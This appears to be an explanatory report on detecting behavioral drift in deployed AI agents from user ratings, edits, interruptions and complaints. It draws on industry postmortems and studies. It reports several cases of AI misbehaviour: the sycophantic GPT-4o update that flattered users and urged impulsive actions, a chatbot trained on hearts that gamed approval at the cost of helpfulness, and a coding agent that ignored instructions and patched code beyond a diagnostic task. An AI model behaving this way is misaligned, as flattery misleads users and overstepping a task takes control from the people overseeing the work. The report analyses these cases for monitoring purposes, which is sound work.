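# Using End-User Corrections and Complaints to Detect Behavioral Drift in Deployed AI Agents

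## What drift means and how a complaint comes about

Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI agent behaves on comparable requests, whatever the cause. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as editing files or running commands, over several steps for a user. The deployer is the organization that runs the agent and can see its logs and user feedback, such as Anthropic for the coding agent Claude Code or OpenAI for its coding agent Codex. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, users of these products suspected a change before the deployer could confirm one. Users undo the agent's edits, stop it halfway through a task, press thumbs-down, tell it that it made a mistake, send bug reports and complain on forums.

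Deployers would like to use these traces to detect drift. But a complaint comes at the end of a chain of events, and a change in the agent is only one of the things that can increase complaints.

### Why tests are not enough

Deployers already run evaluations, in which an agent attempts a fixed set of tasks and a program, a person or another model grades the result. A team can repeat them after every change without exposing users to faults, but they cover only the tasks somebody thought of. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, warns that evaluations can create false confidence when they don't match real usage. It says user feedback surfaces problems nobody anticipated, but is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe issues. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of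 Standards and Technology, adds that controlled tests miss the dynamics of real use and that a model may respond differently to the same input. It lists detecting drift and the overhead of collecting user feedback among the barriers to monitoring.

Evaluations have missed real faults. When Claude Code users complained of worse answers in spring 2026, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic postmortem (a published account of what went wrong in a service, why, and how the company found it), which admits that evaluations had not captured the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. These incidents show that users can see what tests miss, but they don't show how often this happens, because the company chose which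 incidents to write up and complaints that lead nowhere seldom get a postmortem.

### Where drift comes from

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), the tools, the handling of context and the default settings. As Anthropic puts it, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. An agent's behavior can therefore drift even if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

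New weights are the most obvious source of drift. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the extra length made it smarter on hard problems. That is drift under the definition above, even if many users liked it. Prompt changes can also cause drift. To reduce the verbosity, Anthropic added an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words, and in combination with other prompt edits it hurt coding quality. A month earlier, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the new setting. Another source was a bug in the harness. Code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour kept clearing it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

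Faults can also occur below the harness, in the hardware and software that serve the model. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs behind complaints about Claude in August and September 2025, each with different symptoms on different platforms. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces replies that switched language mid-sentence to a bug in how the system picked the model's next words. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

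The remaining source is a change in the users or their tasks while the agent stays the same. This is not strictly behavioral drift, since the requests are no longer comparable, but it can look identical in the feedback. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Some of that gap may arise because people who keep using the product differ from those who stop. Either way, a user base that grows more experienced will interrupt the agent more often, even if the agent hasn't changed. An influx of beginners has the opposite effect, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

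A growing share of Codex sessions ran long enough to trigger compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation and starts again from the summary. Tibo reports that performance falls with each compaction in a session. Users with longer sessions could therefore get worse results from the same agent. If they complained that "it got worse," they would be describing a real decline in their results, but one caused by compaction rather than a change in the agent.

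"Drift" has other meanings in the literature. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it to mean degradation over an extended run of interactions, and reports a median onset of 73 interactions in simulation. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it to mean an agent overstepping its permissions within one multi-step task. If either problem occurs at a constant rate for months, the agent is flawed but has not drifted in the sense used here.

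### What users leave behind

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or score is an explicit rating. Most other signals are implicit feedback, where the deployer infers dissatisfaction from what people do or write while working. The signals differ in how much effort they take from the user and how much the deployer learns from each.

| Signal | Does the user mean it as feedback? | Cost to the user | Context that travels with it |
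|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Yes | A click | Sometimes the score alone, sometimes the conversation |
| Edit to the agent's work | No, the user is repairing it | Seconds to hours | The text before and after, if the deployer can see the files |
| Regeneration (asking for a new answer) | No, the user wants a better one | A click and a wait | The request and both answers, without a reason |
| Interruption | No, the user wants the agent to stop | A keypress and perhaps lost work | The moment of stopping, and a reason if the user types one |
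| Written correction | Yes, but addressed to the agent | A sentence or more | The conversation around it, if the deployer may read it |
| Free-text report | Yes | Minutes | Anything from a full session record to a few remembered details |

The last column depends heavily on product design. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the survey that asks Claude Code users how a session is going records only the rating, and the company receives the transcript only if the user agrees to a separate request. The `/feedback` command sends the whole conversation, including code. A forum post contains only what its author thought to include. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, a user lists specific misbehavior, such as continuing to patch when the task was only diagnostic, and names the languages the project uses. The post describes the symptoms well, but an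 engineer would still need the session itself to look for the fault.

Implicit signals need careful definition, because much of what looks like annoyance is ordinary work. In this field, pushback is a user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the agent's preceding work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) excludes messages that give the next step, answer the agent's question or add information the agent could not have had. It counts interruptions as pushback, whereas *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. *SWE-chat*'s data come from open-source developers who agreed to publish their coding sessions. In the Claude Code portion, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on 45.7%, so the two definitions would give the same sessions quite different scores.

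Users often interrupt agents for harmless reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive; and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone.

### From a change to a count

Suppose a deployer ships a fault. Before it adds one to any tally, five things have to happen.

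A fault has to affect a user's session before the user can complain about it. The reasoning bug in Claude Code, for instance, affected only sessions that had sat idle for an hour or more.

Users have to notice a problem before they can complain about it, and people delegate to agents partly so they don't have to watch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but the company also takes the figure as a sign that review can become habitual.

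Next, the user has to blame the agent rather than a vague request or a slow network, which might seem just as likely. Users can also blame the wrong thing. Codex users complained that tasks took much longer than expected, but Tibo found no general slowdown in the service. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

The user then has to say something about the problem, and many just fix it by hand and carry on. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions and could identify only the failures that developers objected to in the conversation. The logs they used did not record silent rejections or direct edits. They note that this hides some kinds of failure more than others, because developers tend to comment when an agent breaks an explicit rule but may just fix a small bug.

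Finally, the deployer's systems have to record the reaction and classify it correctly. For example, settings that switch off telemetry also switch off Claude Code's session survey.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough measure of how often users show no overt reaction to a failure. The study used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations that contained a failure, 79% showed no overt sign of it from the user, 12% had a clearly visible failure, and the rest were mixed. The 79% includes both users who never noticed the failure and users who noticed and left. The exact percentage probably does not carry over to agents, because most of the chats were a single question and answer, and a coding agent's user has more chances to discover that something is broken.

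Put together, the steps give the expected number of signals in a period:

**expected signals = N × P(affected) × P(notices) × P(blames) × P(reacts) × P(recorded) + B**

N is the number of sessions, and each probability applies to the sessions that passed all the earlier steps. The formula assumes at most one drift-related signal per session. B is the number of background signals, which would have occurred anyway, for unrelated reasons or through misclassification.

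Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a week and a fault affects 5% of them, or 5,000. Users notice the fault in 40% of those sessions (2,000) and blame the agent in 40% of the cases they notice (800). A quarter of the users who blame the agent send a report (200), and the deployer's system records and correctly classifies 40% of the reports, or 80. This example assumes for now that there are no background complaints.

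The following week the count is 160. The fault may have spread to 10% of sessions, but any of several other changes would produce the same count. A widely read post could have taught people to recognize the symptom, so that 80% noticed it. Users who previously suspected their own prompts could have begun blaming the agent twice as often. A more prominent button could have raised the reporting rate from 25% to 50%, or a better classifier could have caught 80% of reports instead of 40%. The number of sessions could also have doubled, which is why deployers usually divide counts by usage. Of these changes, only the spread of the fault means that the agent's behavior got worse.

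Deployers cause some of these shifts themselves. During its 2025 investigation, OpenAI redesigned the Codex `/feedback` command and set out to publicize it to get more reports. Tibo says the team was soon triaging (sorting by credibility, severity and likely cause) more than 100 issues a day. The reports were useful for finding bugs, but nobody could compare their number with the counts from earlier weeks.

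If 800 unrelated reports also arrive each week, a doubling of the reports caused by the fault, from 80 to 160, raises the total from 880 to 960, or only 9%. Pushback is so common that this background hides small faults, and the background also changes over time. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier release of the SWE-chat data in which users pushed back in 41% of turns and 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commit, the saved version of the project. Baumann and colleagues report 45.7% and 59.4% for the later release. The rise in pushback suggests more dissatisfaction, while the rise in surviving code suggests less. The dataset roughly tripled between releases, so a different mix of people and projects may explain much of both changes.

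### Three uses of feedback

A deployer can ask three things of these counts, and each needs different terms of the formula to behave.

A deployer can use complaint counts to detect a change in the agent without knowing how likely users are to notice or report a fault. If those probabilities and the background rate of complaints stay roughly constant from week to week, a jump in the count is probably due to the agent.

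Locating the cause means finding which model, software version, server or setting the problem comes from. The natural method is to compare slices of traffic that share some property. If a load balancer assigns sessions to two server clusters more or less at random, users on both should be equally likely to notice and report problems, so a difference in reports per session points to the hardware. The comparison is weaker between new and experienced users because their habits already differ. The method also requires correctly labeled reports. The redesigned Codex command, for example, let OpenAI tie feedback to a specific cluster and type of hardware. The conversation alone often doesn't reveal the cause, and Tang and colleagues could not determine it in 26.85% of the failures they confirmed.

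Estimating how many users are affected is the most demanding task, because the deployer has to work backwards through the formula from the number of reports. In the invented example, the rates for the four steps after "affected" multiply to 0.016, so 80 reports imply 5,000 affected sessions. If users actually notice the fault only 20% of the time, the same 80 reports imply 10,000.

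## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Explicit ratings are the easiest feedback to count. The user has already chosen thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the deployer doesn't need a classifier to decide whether a message was a complaint. Companies also use ratings to judge new versions before launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT partly because it had received good ratings, then withdrew it within days.

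### How deployers collect ratings

Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback* describes the usual design for web developers. Each response has two thumb buttons, and a thumbs-down opens a dialog with a list of possible reasons and an optional text box. Rating takes more effort in some products. In Meta's AI chatbot, users have to press and hold a message before they can give it a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

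Claude Code prompts users for ratings with a session survey that appears from time to time, and users can change how often. According to Anthropic, the survey is on by default when customers run Claude Code through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, but the `/feedback` command is off. A score without comments may be the only deliberate feedback Anthropic receives from those customers.

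Employers can turn ratings off. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a single toggle that controls thumbs ratings for a whole organization. OpenAI leaves feedback off in the Playground, a web page where developers try out models, until an account owner enables it. Members then see a thumbs-down button. When a large customer changes such a setting, its employees' ratings suddenly start or stop.

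People may not find the buttons even where they exist. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with eBay, documented the feedback designs of 32 generative AI products, and common problems included hidden entry points and unclear wording. Because designs vary so much, the rating rate for one product is a poor guide to the rate for another.

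### How few responses get one

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. The 372 developers took about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. About 2% of conversations contained a rating. Users of Meta's chatbot give hearts to roughly 0.1% of its messages, though a heart can only express approval and requires a long press.

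People give ratings far more often when asked to as part of a study. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. This ratio, 86.5%, is a conservative estimate of the share of conversations covered, because one form could cover several.

Suppose users rate 2% of sessions at the invented deployer from the previous section, which has 100,000 sessions a week and a fault in 5% of them. It receives 2,000 ratings a week, about 100 of them from affected sessions if users who encounter the fault are no more likely to rate than anyone else. If 80% of ratings are normally positive and the fault cuts that to 50% in affected sessions, the overall share falls from 80% to 78.5%. With 2,000 ratings, chance alone typically moves the share by about one point, so a serious fault in one session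 out of 20 would barely show. The drop would be larger if annoyed users rated more often than satisfied ones, which they may well do.

Even very large products run into this limit. Meta ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to different versions of its chatbot over the same period. Each version received at least a million prompts. One version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to nearly 19%.

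### What else moves the score

A deployer can get more ratings by asking for them, but asking changes who responds. The best evidence comes from the video game store Steam, which in October 2019 began prompting players to review a game after about three hours of play. The daily number of reviews roughly quadrupled, from 17,000 to 70,000. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, studied 21.6 million Steam reviews of 315 games. Each review records how long its author had played, so they could compare reviews from just above and just below the three-hour mark, before and after Steam introduced the prompt.

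The prompt led to 4.25 times as many reviews just above the three-hour mark as just below it. It also raised the share of positive reviews just above the mark by 6.6 percentage points, after accounting for the gap that existed before the prompt. The share rose because the prompt reached players who liked a game enough to keep playing but wouldn't have written a review unasked, not because the games improved at three hours.

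The score also became slower to fall. Chen and colleagues tracked reviews from the first two hours of play, which the prompt didn't affect, to see whether a game was losing favor. In the group just above the mark, a label with fixed percentage boundaries, like Steam's own, responded to 42% of downturns in those early reviews before the prompt and 12% afterwards. In the group just below, it responded to 41% before and 47% afterwards.

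Part of the reason is that the same change in the ratio of positive to negative ratings moves a score less the further the score is from 50%. The score is *R* = *L* / (*L* + *V*), where *L* is the number of positive ratings and *V* the number of negative ones. A small change in ln(*L*/*V*) moves the score by *R*(1 − *R*) times that change. This factor is 0.25 when half the ratings are positive and only 0.09 when 90% are. If negative ratings double and positive ratings stay the same, a score of 50% drops to 33%, but a score of 90% drops only to 82%. The added reviews were also about half as responsive to changes in the game as the voluntary ones.

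The reviews still contained most of the information. After adjusting for the larger number of reviews, Chen and colleagues found no clear loss in how well reviews tracked the early ones. Failures that the developers publicly acknowledged moved the overall score by 2.9 points, up from 1.0, because those failures showed up as complaints. A thumbs-up share is the same kind of ratio, so a deployer that adds a survey should expect its old alarm thresholds to stop triggering and should reset them. It could also separately track thumbs-down ratings per session, which extra praise doesn't dilute.

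Asking users for ratings can also reduce the number they volunteer. Chen and colleagues cite a study of hotels that joined TripAdvisor's program for soliciting reviews. The total number of reviews rose 34.3% and average ratings went up, but unsolicited reviews fell 15.5%.

More detailed feedback may push opinion the other way. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of a simulated system that located objects in images. Participants who corrected the outlines by hand judged the system less accurate than those who only marked answers right or wrong. Everyone thought it got worse over time. When the researchers repeated the design with a text-sorting task, participants thought the system was improving. These were short experiments with simple systems, but in both, participants perceived drift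 although the system's accuracy never changed.

A change in what people use the product for can also move the average rating, even if the model stays the same. A study of ChatGPT usage quoted in National Review found that requests for information or advice get better ratings than requests for the model to produce something, and that the first kind is growing faster. If questions earned 85% thumbs-up and tasks 75%, a shift from an even split to 70% questions would raise the average from 80% to 82%.

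Long-term trends in ratings are hard to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Anthropic released new models during that year, so some of the increase is probably real improvement. But software development also shrank as a share of the rated interactions, and Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that different people had started to leave ratings.

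### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test avoids most of these problems. Both groups use the same buttons in the same week, so any difference in their ratings is due to the new version, apart from chance. OpenAI ran such a test before the GPT-4o update and still got a misleading result.

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. It published the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, just after withdrawing the update, and the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

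The company had already shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It makes these updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the resulting model.

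For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

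In the usual review, the candidate generally did well on fixed test sets. OpenAI's A/B tests normally measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers, who spend hours talking with a model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks," were less comfortable. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which their testing did not explicitly cover. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy either.

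The company had favorable numbers, but a few people were uneasy. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later said that launching was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the following two days, OpenAI watched how people used the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

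In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) says the company's biggest miss was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

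### Why worse behavior can earn better ratings

The test correctly measured whether people liked the new version, and OpenAI took the result as evidence that the version was better. The company now says that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. On a rating chart, a shift toward flattery would have looked like an improvement.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude's ratings. They used an AI model to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Among conversations where the harm seemed to have happened already, those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still scored above average. Those in which users had acted on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending a message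 it had drafted, scored well below average, and many of these users said they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same people would have rated a different answer, but the contrast suggests that ratings reflect harm when users have recognized it by the time they rate.

Users' ratings can also miss ordinary mistakes. In a trial of an AI physics tutor, *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) compared students' ratings of how correct the tutor's comments seemed with the judgments of two human raters. Students gave correct comments an average of 4.3 out of 5 and incorrect ones 4.0. The comparison included only nine incorrect cases, too few to rule out a moderate difference. But a model that Han and colleagues trained at Meta to predict which responses would get a heart was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

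People can learn how far to trust a model if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who saw the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory, and that in areas like financial or career advice it may come late or be hard to interpret. Users of a coding agent can check its work more easily by running the code. But if they click thumbs-up when the agent reports success, before running anything, they are rating the agent's report rather than the code.

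Ratings can also fall when an agent's behavior improves. Han and colleagues noticed that users seldom react positively to a refusal, even an appropriate one. So if a deployer fixes an agent that was too willing to carry out dangerous requests, some of its ratings will probably go down.

### When the rating is also the reward

A second problem with the GPT-4o update was that OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A version that had learned to get approval would do well in both training and evaluation, whatever else had changed.

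A rating normally reflects several things, such as whether the answer helped and whether it was pleasant to read. If nobody trains on the rating, versions that help more will tend to score higher, so the rating is a fair guide to helpfulness. Training on it rewards anything that raises the score, and pleasantness may be easier to increase than usefulness. The deployer then can't tell from a higher score which of the two improved.

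Han and colleagues at Meta built a model that predicted how likely a chatbot response was to get a heart. It appeared to be an excellent monitor when they checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to win hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in A/B tests.

They then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained one version with a moderate weight on hearts and another with a heavy weight.

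| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Heavy weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column reflects a pattern in the training data. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on those hearts led the heavily trained version to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

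The increase in hearts was real, since it came from live users in a randomized test. Anyone who watched only the hearts would have picked the version with the lowest helpfulness score. Han and colleagues caught the problem because they had other measures and read the responses.

OpenAI's case is less clear because the April update combined several changes, and the company published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Even so, a deployer that trains on ratings needs at least one measure of behavior that it doesn't train on, such as expert review of a random sample of conversations.

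### What ratings can still catch

Ratings still have some value. In its post explaining the failure, OpenAI also says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The user may be complaining about style or an unwelcome refusal, but the rating points an engineer to a specific response, often with the conversation attached.

Ratings also correlate with other signs of satisfaction. Nam and colleagues used software to classify the tone of developers' messages as positive or negative. Tone and rating were significantly associated in the 32 turns that had both a clear tone and a thumbs rating. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same increase in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. These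 correlations are modest and don't show that better answers made anyone stay.

The Claude data offer weak evidence that ratings can reflect a fault across a whole product. The thumbs-up share fell from 83.5% in August 2025 to 81.2% in September, then rose to 83.7% in October. With about 43,000 rated interactions sampled each month, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The infrastructure bugs that InfoQ describes affected Claude in August and September, so the timing roughly fits. But the share had also fallen by 2.3 points between October and November 2024, and someone watching the chart in September 2025 could not have told whether the new drop reflected a fault.

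In the GPT-4o episode, user feedback helped expose within three days of launch what prelaunch tests had missed. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that feedback was thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In its first post, it thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this," which suggests that written complaints played a part. The audience had also grown from a small test group to ChatGPT's general users. OpenAI also attributes the earlier miss to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

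OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the doubts are qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to experts' spot checks, and release some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. It promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance, so users who noticed a difference had little to attribute it to.

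OpenAI also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback. That should help with flattery if users tire of it. But long-term signals arrive late, and a measure that takes weeks to settle would not have helped OpenAI during the weekend after the launch. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder to predict from a model's responses.

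## Edits, regenerations and interruptions

Few users rate an agent's work, but everyone who relies on it keeps, changes, undoes or discards it, and software can log those actions without asking for feedback. The logs give a deployer far more data than thumbs ratings do, but they are harder to interpret because people also do these things for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality.

| Action | How a deployer can measure it | Reasons other than a fault |
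|---|---|---|
| Edit or deletion | Compare the agent's text with what the user later saves | Personal style, a new requirement, a draft the user always meant to finish by hand |
| Regeneration | Count requests for a new answer to the same prompt | Wanting variety, trying another model, a dropped connection |
| Undo | Count reversals of the agent's changes | Trying an idea and dropping it, checking whether a bug is older than the change |
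| Interruption | Count turns that the user stops early | Adding a forgotten detail, taking over the next step |
| Abandonment | Count sessions with no further message or saved work within a set time | Having the answer already, finishing by hand, going to lunch |

The user's next actions can help separate these explanations. Someone who regenerates a list of slogans five times and copies two of them was probably browsing, but someone who asks for the same bug fix three times and then leaves probably never got one that worked.

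Users of coding agents can also repeat a request by retyping it. In one session that Baumann and colleagues collected, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, and it started running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word. A simple count of interruptions would not distinguish this from a user stopping the agent to mention a file name, although the repeated request is much stronger evidence of a misunderstanding.

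### How much of the work survives

One way to measure an edit is by its size. Edit distance gives this size as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The unit can be a character, a word or a line.

Edit distance measures how much the user changed, which can be very different from how much was wrong. Suppose an agent writes `timeout = 30` and the user changes it to `timeout = 60`. The edit distance is one character out of 12, or 8%, even if the short timeout was crashing the program. Renaming a variable from `count` to `total` in 25 places takes 100 single-character changes but doesn't change how the program runs.

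Survival measures look at what the user kept. Baumann and colleagues use two of them:

**coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote**

**code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines present when the agent finished**

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user objects to 20 of them, and the agent replaces them with 20 new ones. It has now written 120 lines, and 100 remain. The user then deletes 25 and rewrites 5 by hand before committing, so 70 of the agent's lines survive. Coding efficiency is 70/120, or 58%, while the code survival rate is 70/100, or 70%. Only coding efficiency falls when the agent has to redo its work.

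Both measures can miss useful code. If the user moves the agent's function to another file or restructures it, a line-by-line comparison may count it as lost. Both also stop at the commit, so they miss the correction if a developer discovers a bug the next day. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes the "Keep Rate" used by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. This is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A longer interval catches more late corrections, but it also picks up more ordinary rewriting and delays any alarm.

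Code completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a developer types, often use a quicker measure called the acceptance rate. This is the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts, usually by pressing Tab. It is available within seconds but reveals little about what happens afterwards. According to a metrics guide, Hivel's *GitHub Copilot*, an accepted suggestion still counts if the developer later deletes it.

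The acceptance rate also depends on how often the tool makes a suggestion. Devin's *The Golden Metrics*, which comes from a competitor of GitHub Copilot, argues that Copilot's 30% rate looks good partly because the tool attempts fewer suggestions. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30. If an update withholds the 50 least promising ones and developers accept 20 of the rest, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40%, but developers accept a third fewer suggestions. Some may prefer seeing fewer suggestions, but the acceptance rate alone can't show whether they do.

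### Friction in sessions that succeed

SWE-chat, the coding-session dataset introduced earlier, gives an idea of how much friction is normal. Baumann and colleagues gathered it through Entire, a command-line tool that developers install to record their sessions and link them to the code they commit. It includes only public repositories, which are online project folders that keep a history of every change. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user messages, or about 13 per session.

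Coding efficiency, the share of agent-written lines that survived into commits, was 59.4% across the dataset, and the code survival rate was 65.4%. The biggest loss was code that users decided not to commit, which made up about 30% of the agents' lines. At the 45.7% pushback rate given earlier for Claude Code, a session of average length would contain about six objections.

A language model rated the sessions' success out of 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or above. Two people also rated 100 sessions by hand, and their average score was 50 or above for 88 of them.

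Pushback is unlikely to come only from the sessions that went badly. About one session in eight scored below 50, and those sessions would have to contain nearly half of all turns to account for all the pushback. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker," Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the details.

However, 50 is a modest standard. Under the scoring instructions, a score of 50 to 69 means the agent made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place. The model must also mark sessions down when users have to keep correcting the agent, yet most sessions still scored at least 50.

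A deployer therefore needs to know the usual amount of friction for each kind of work to recognize an unusual amount. Users pushed back on about three-quarters of turns in front-end work (the visible parts of a website or app). Requests to write code also drew more interruptions and pushback than requests to explain or test it. If more users start building websites, pushback will probably rise even if the agent stays the same.

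A more serious gap for anyone looking for faults is that SWE-chat has no record of sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because Entire publishes a session's log together with a commit. The average success score is 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero. If a fault made more users give up, its worst cases would be missing from the data.

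Deployers can often see abandoned sessions in their own logs, but they have to guess why the user left. They can't reliably tell by checking whether the final commit contains the agent's code. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all of the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as understanding the project or finding bugs. Treating the absence of agent code as failure would count all of those sessions as failures.

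### Why experienced users interrupt more

How often users interrupt an agent depends on how they supervise it, even though an interruption looks like a clearer signal than an edit because the user has to step in while the agent is working. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than beginners, but they also give the agent more freedom. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

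Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they tend to approve each action before the agent takes it, and can block a bad command by refusing permission. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default settings at the time, which required users to approve actions by hand, may also explain some of the pattern.

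Changing that default can therefore change the number of interruptions even if the agent makes the same mistakes as before. When Anthropic later made auto mode the default, some users who would have refused permission may have started interrupting instead.

A change in the mix of users can hide a fault as well as look like one. Suppose half of an agent's turns come from beginners, who interrupt 5% of them, and half from experienced users, who interrupt 9%. The overall rate is 7%. If more beginners arrive and their share of turns rises to three-quarters, the rate falls to 6%. If a fault then makes both groups interrupt a sixth more often, the rate returns to 7%. A chart of the overall rate would show nothing unusual, but separate charts for the two groups would show the increase.

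Separating interruptions by reason should help too. Anthropic found that 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code, and 5% from users who changed their requirements. A rise in either share would be weak evidence that the agent had changed. A rise in the 17% that involved slow, hanging or excessive work would be a better reason to investigate. Claude sorted the interruptions, though, so a change in the sorting model could also change these shares.

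In 32% of the interrupted turns that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent had just left plan mode, in which it drafts a plan before changing any files. These users apparently wanted to redirect the work before it began, which is one purpose of a plan. Redesigning plan mode could therefore make interruptions much more or less frequent without changing the quality of the code.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the expected pattern if people intervene less when an agent performs better. However, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the staff may have changed how they worked. They were presumably also gaining experience, but that is unlikely to explain the fall, since more experienced users among the public interrupt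 more often.

### Two releases that point in opposite directions

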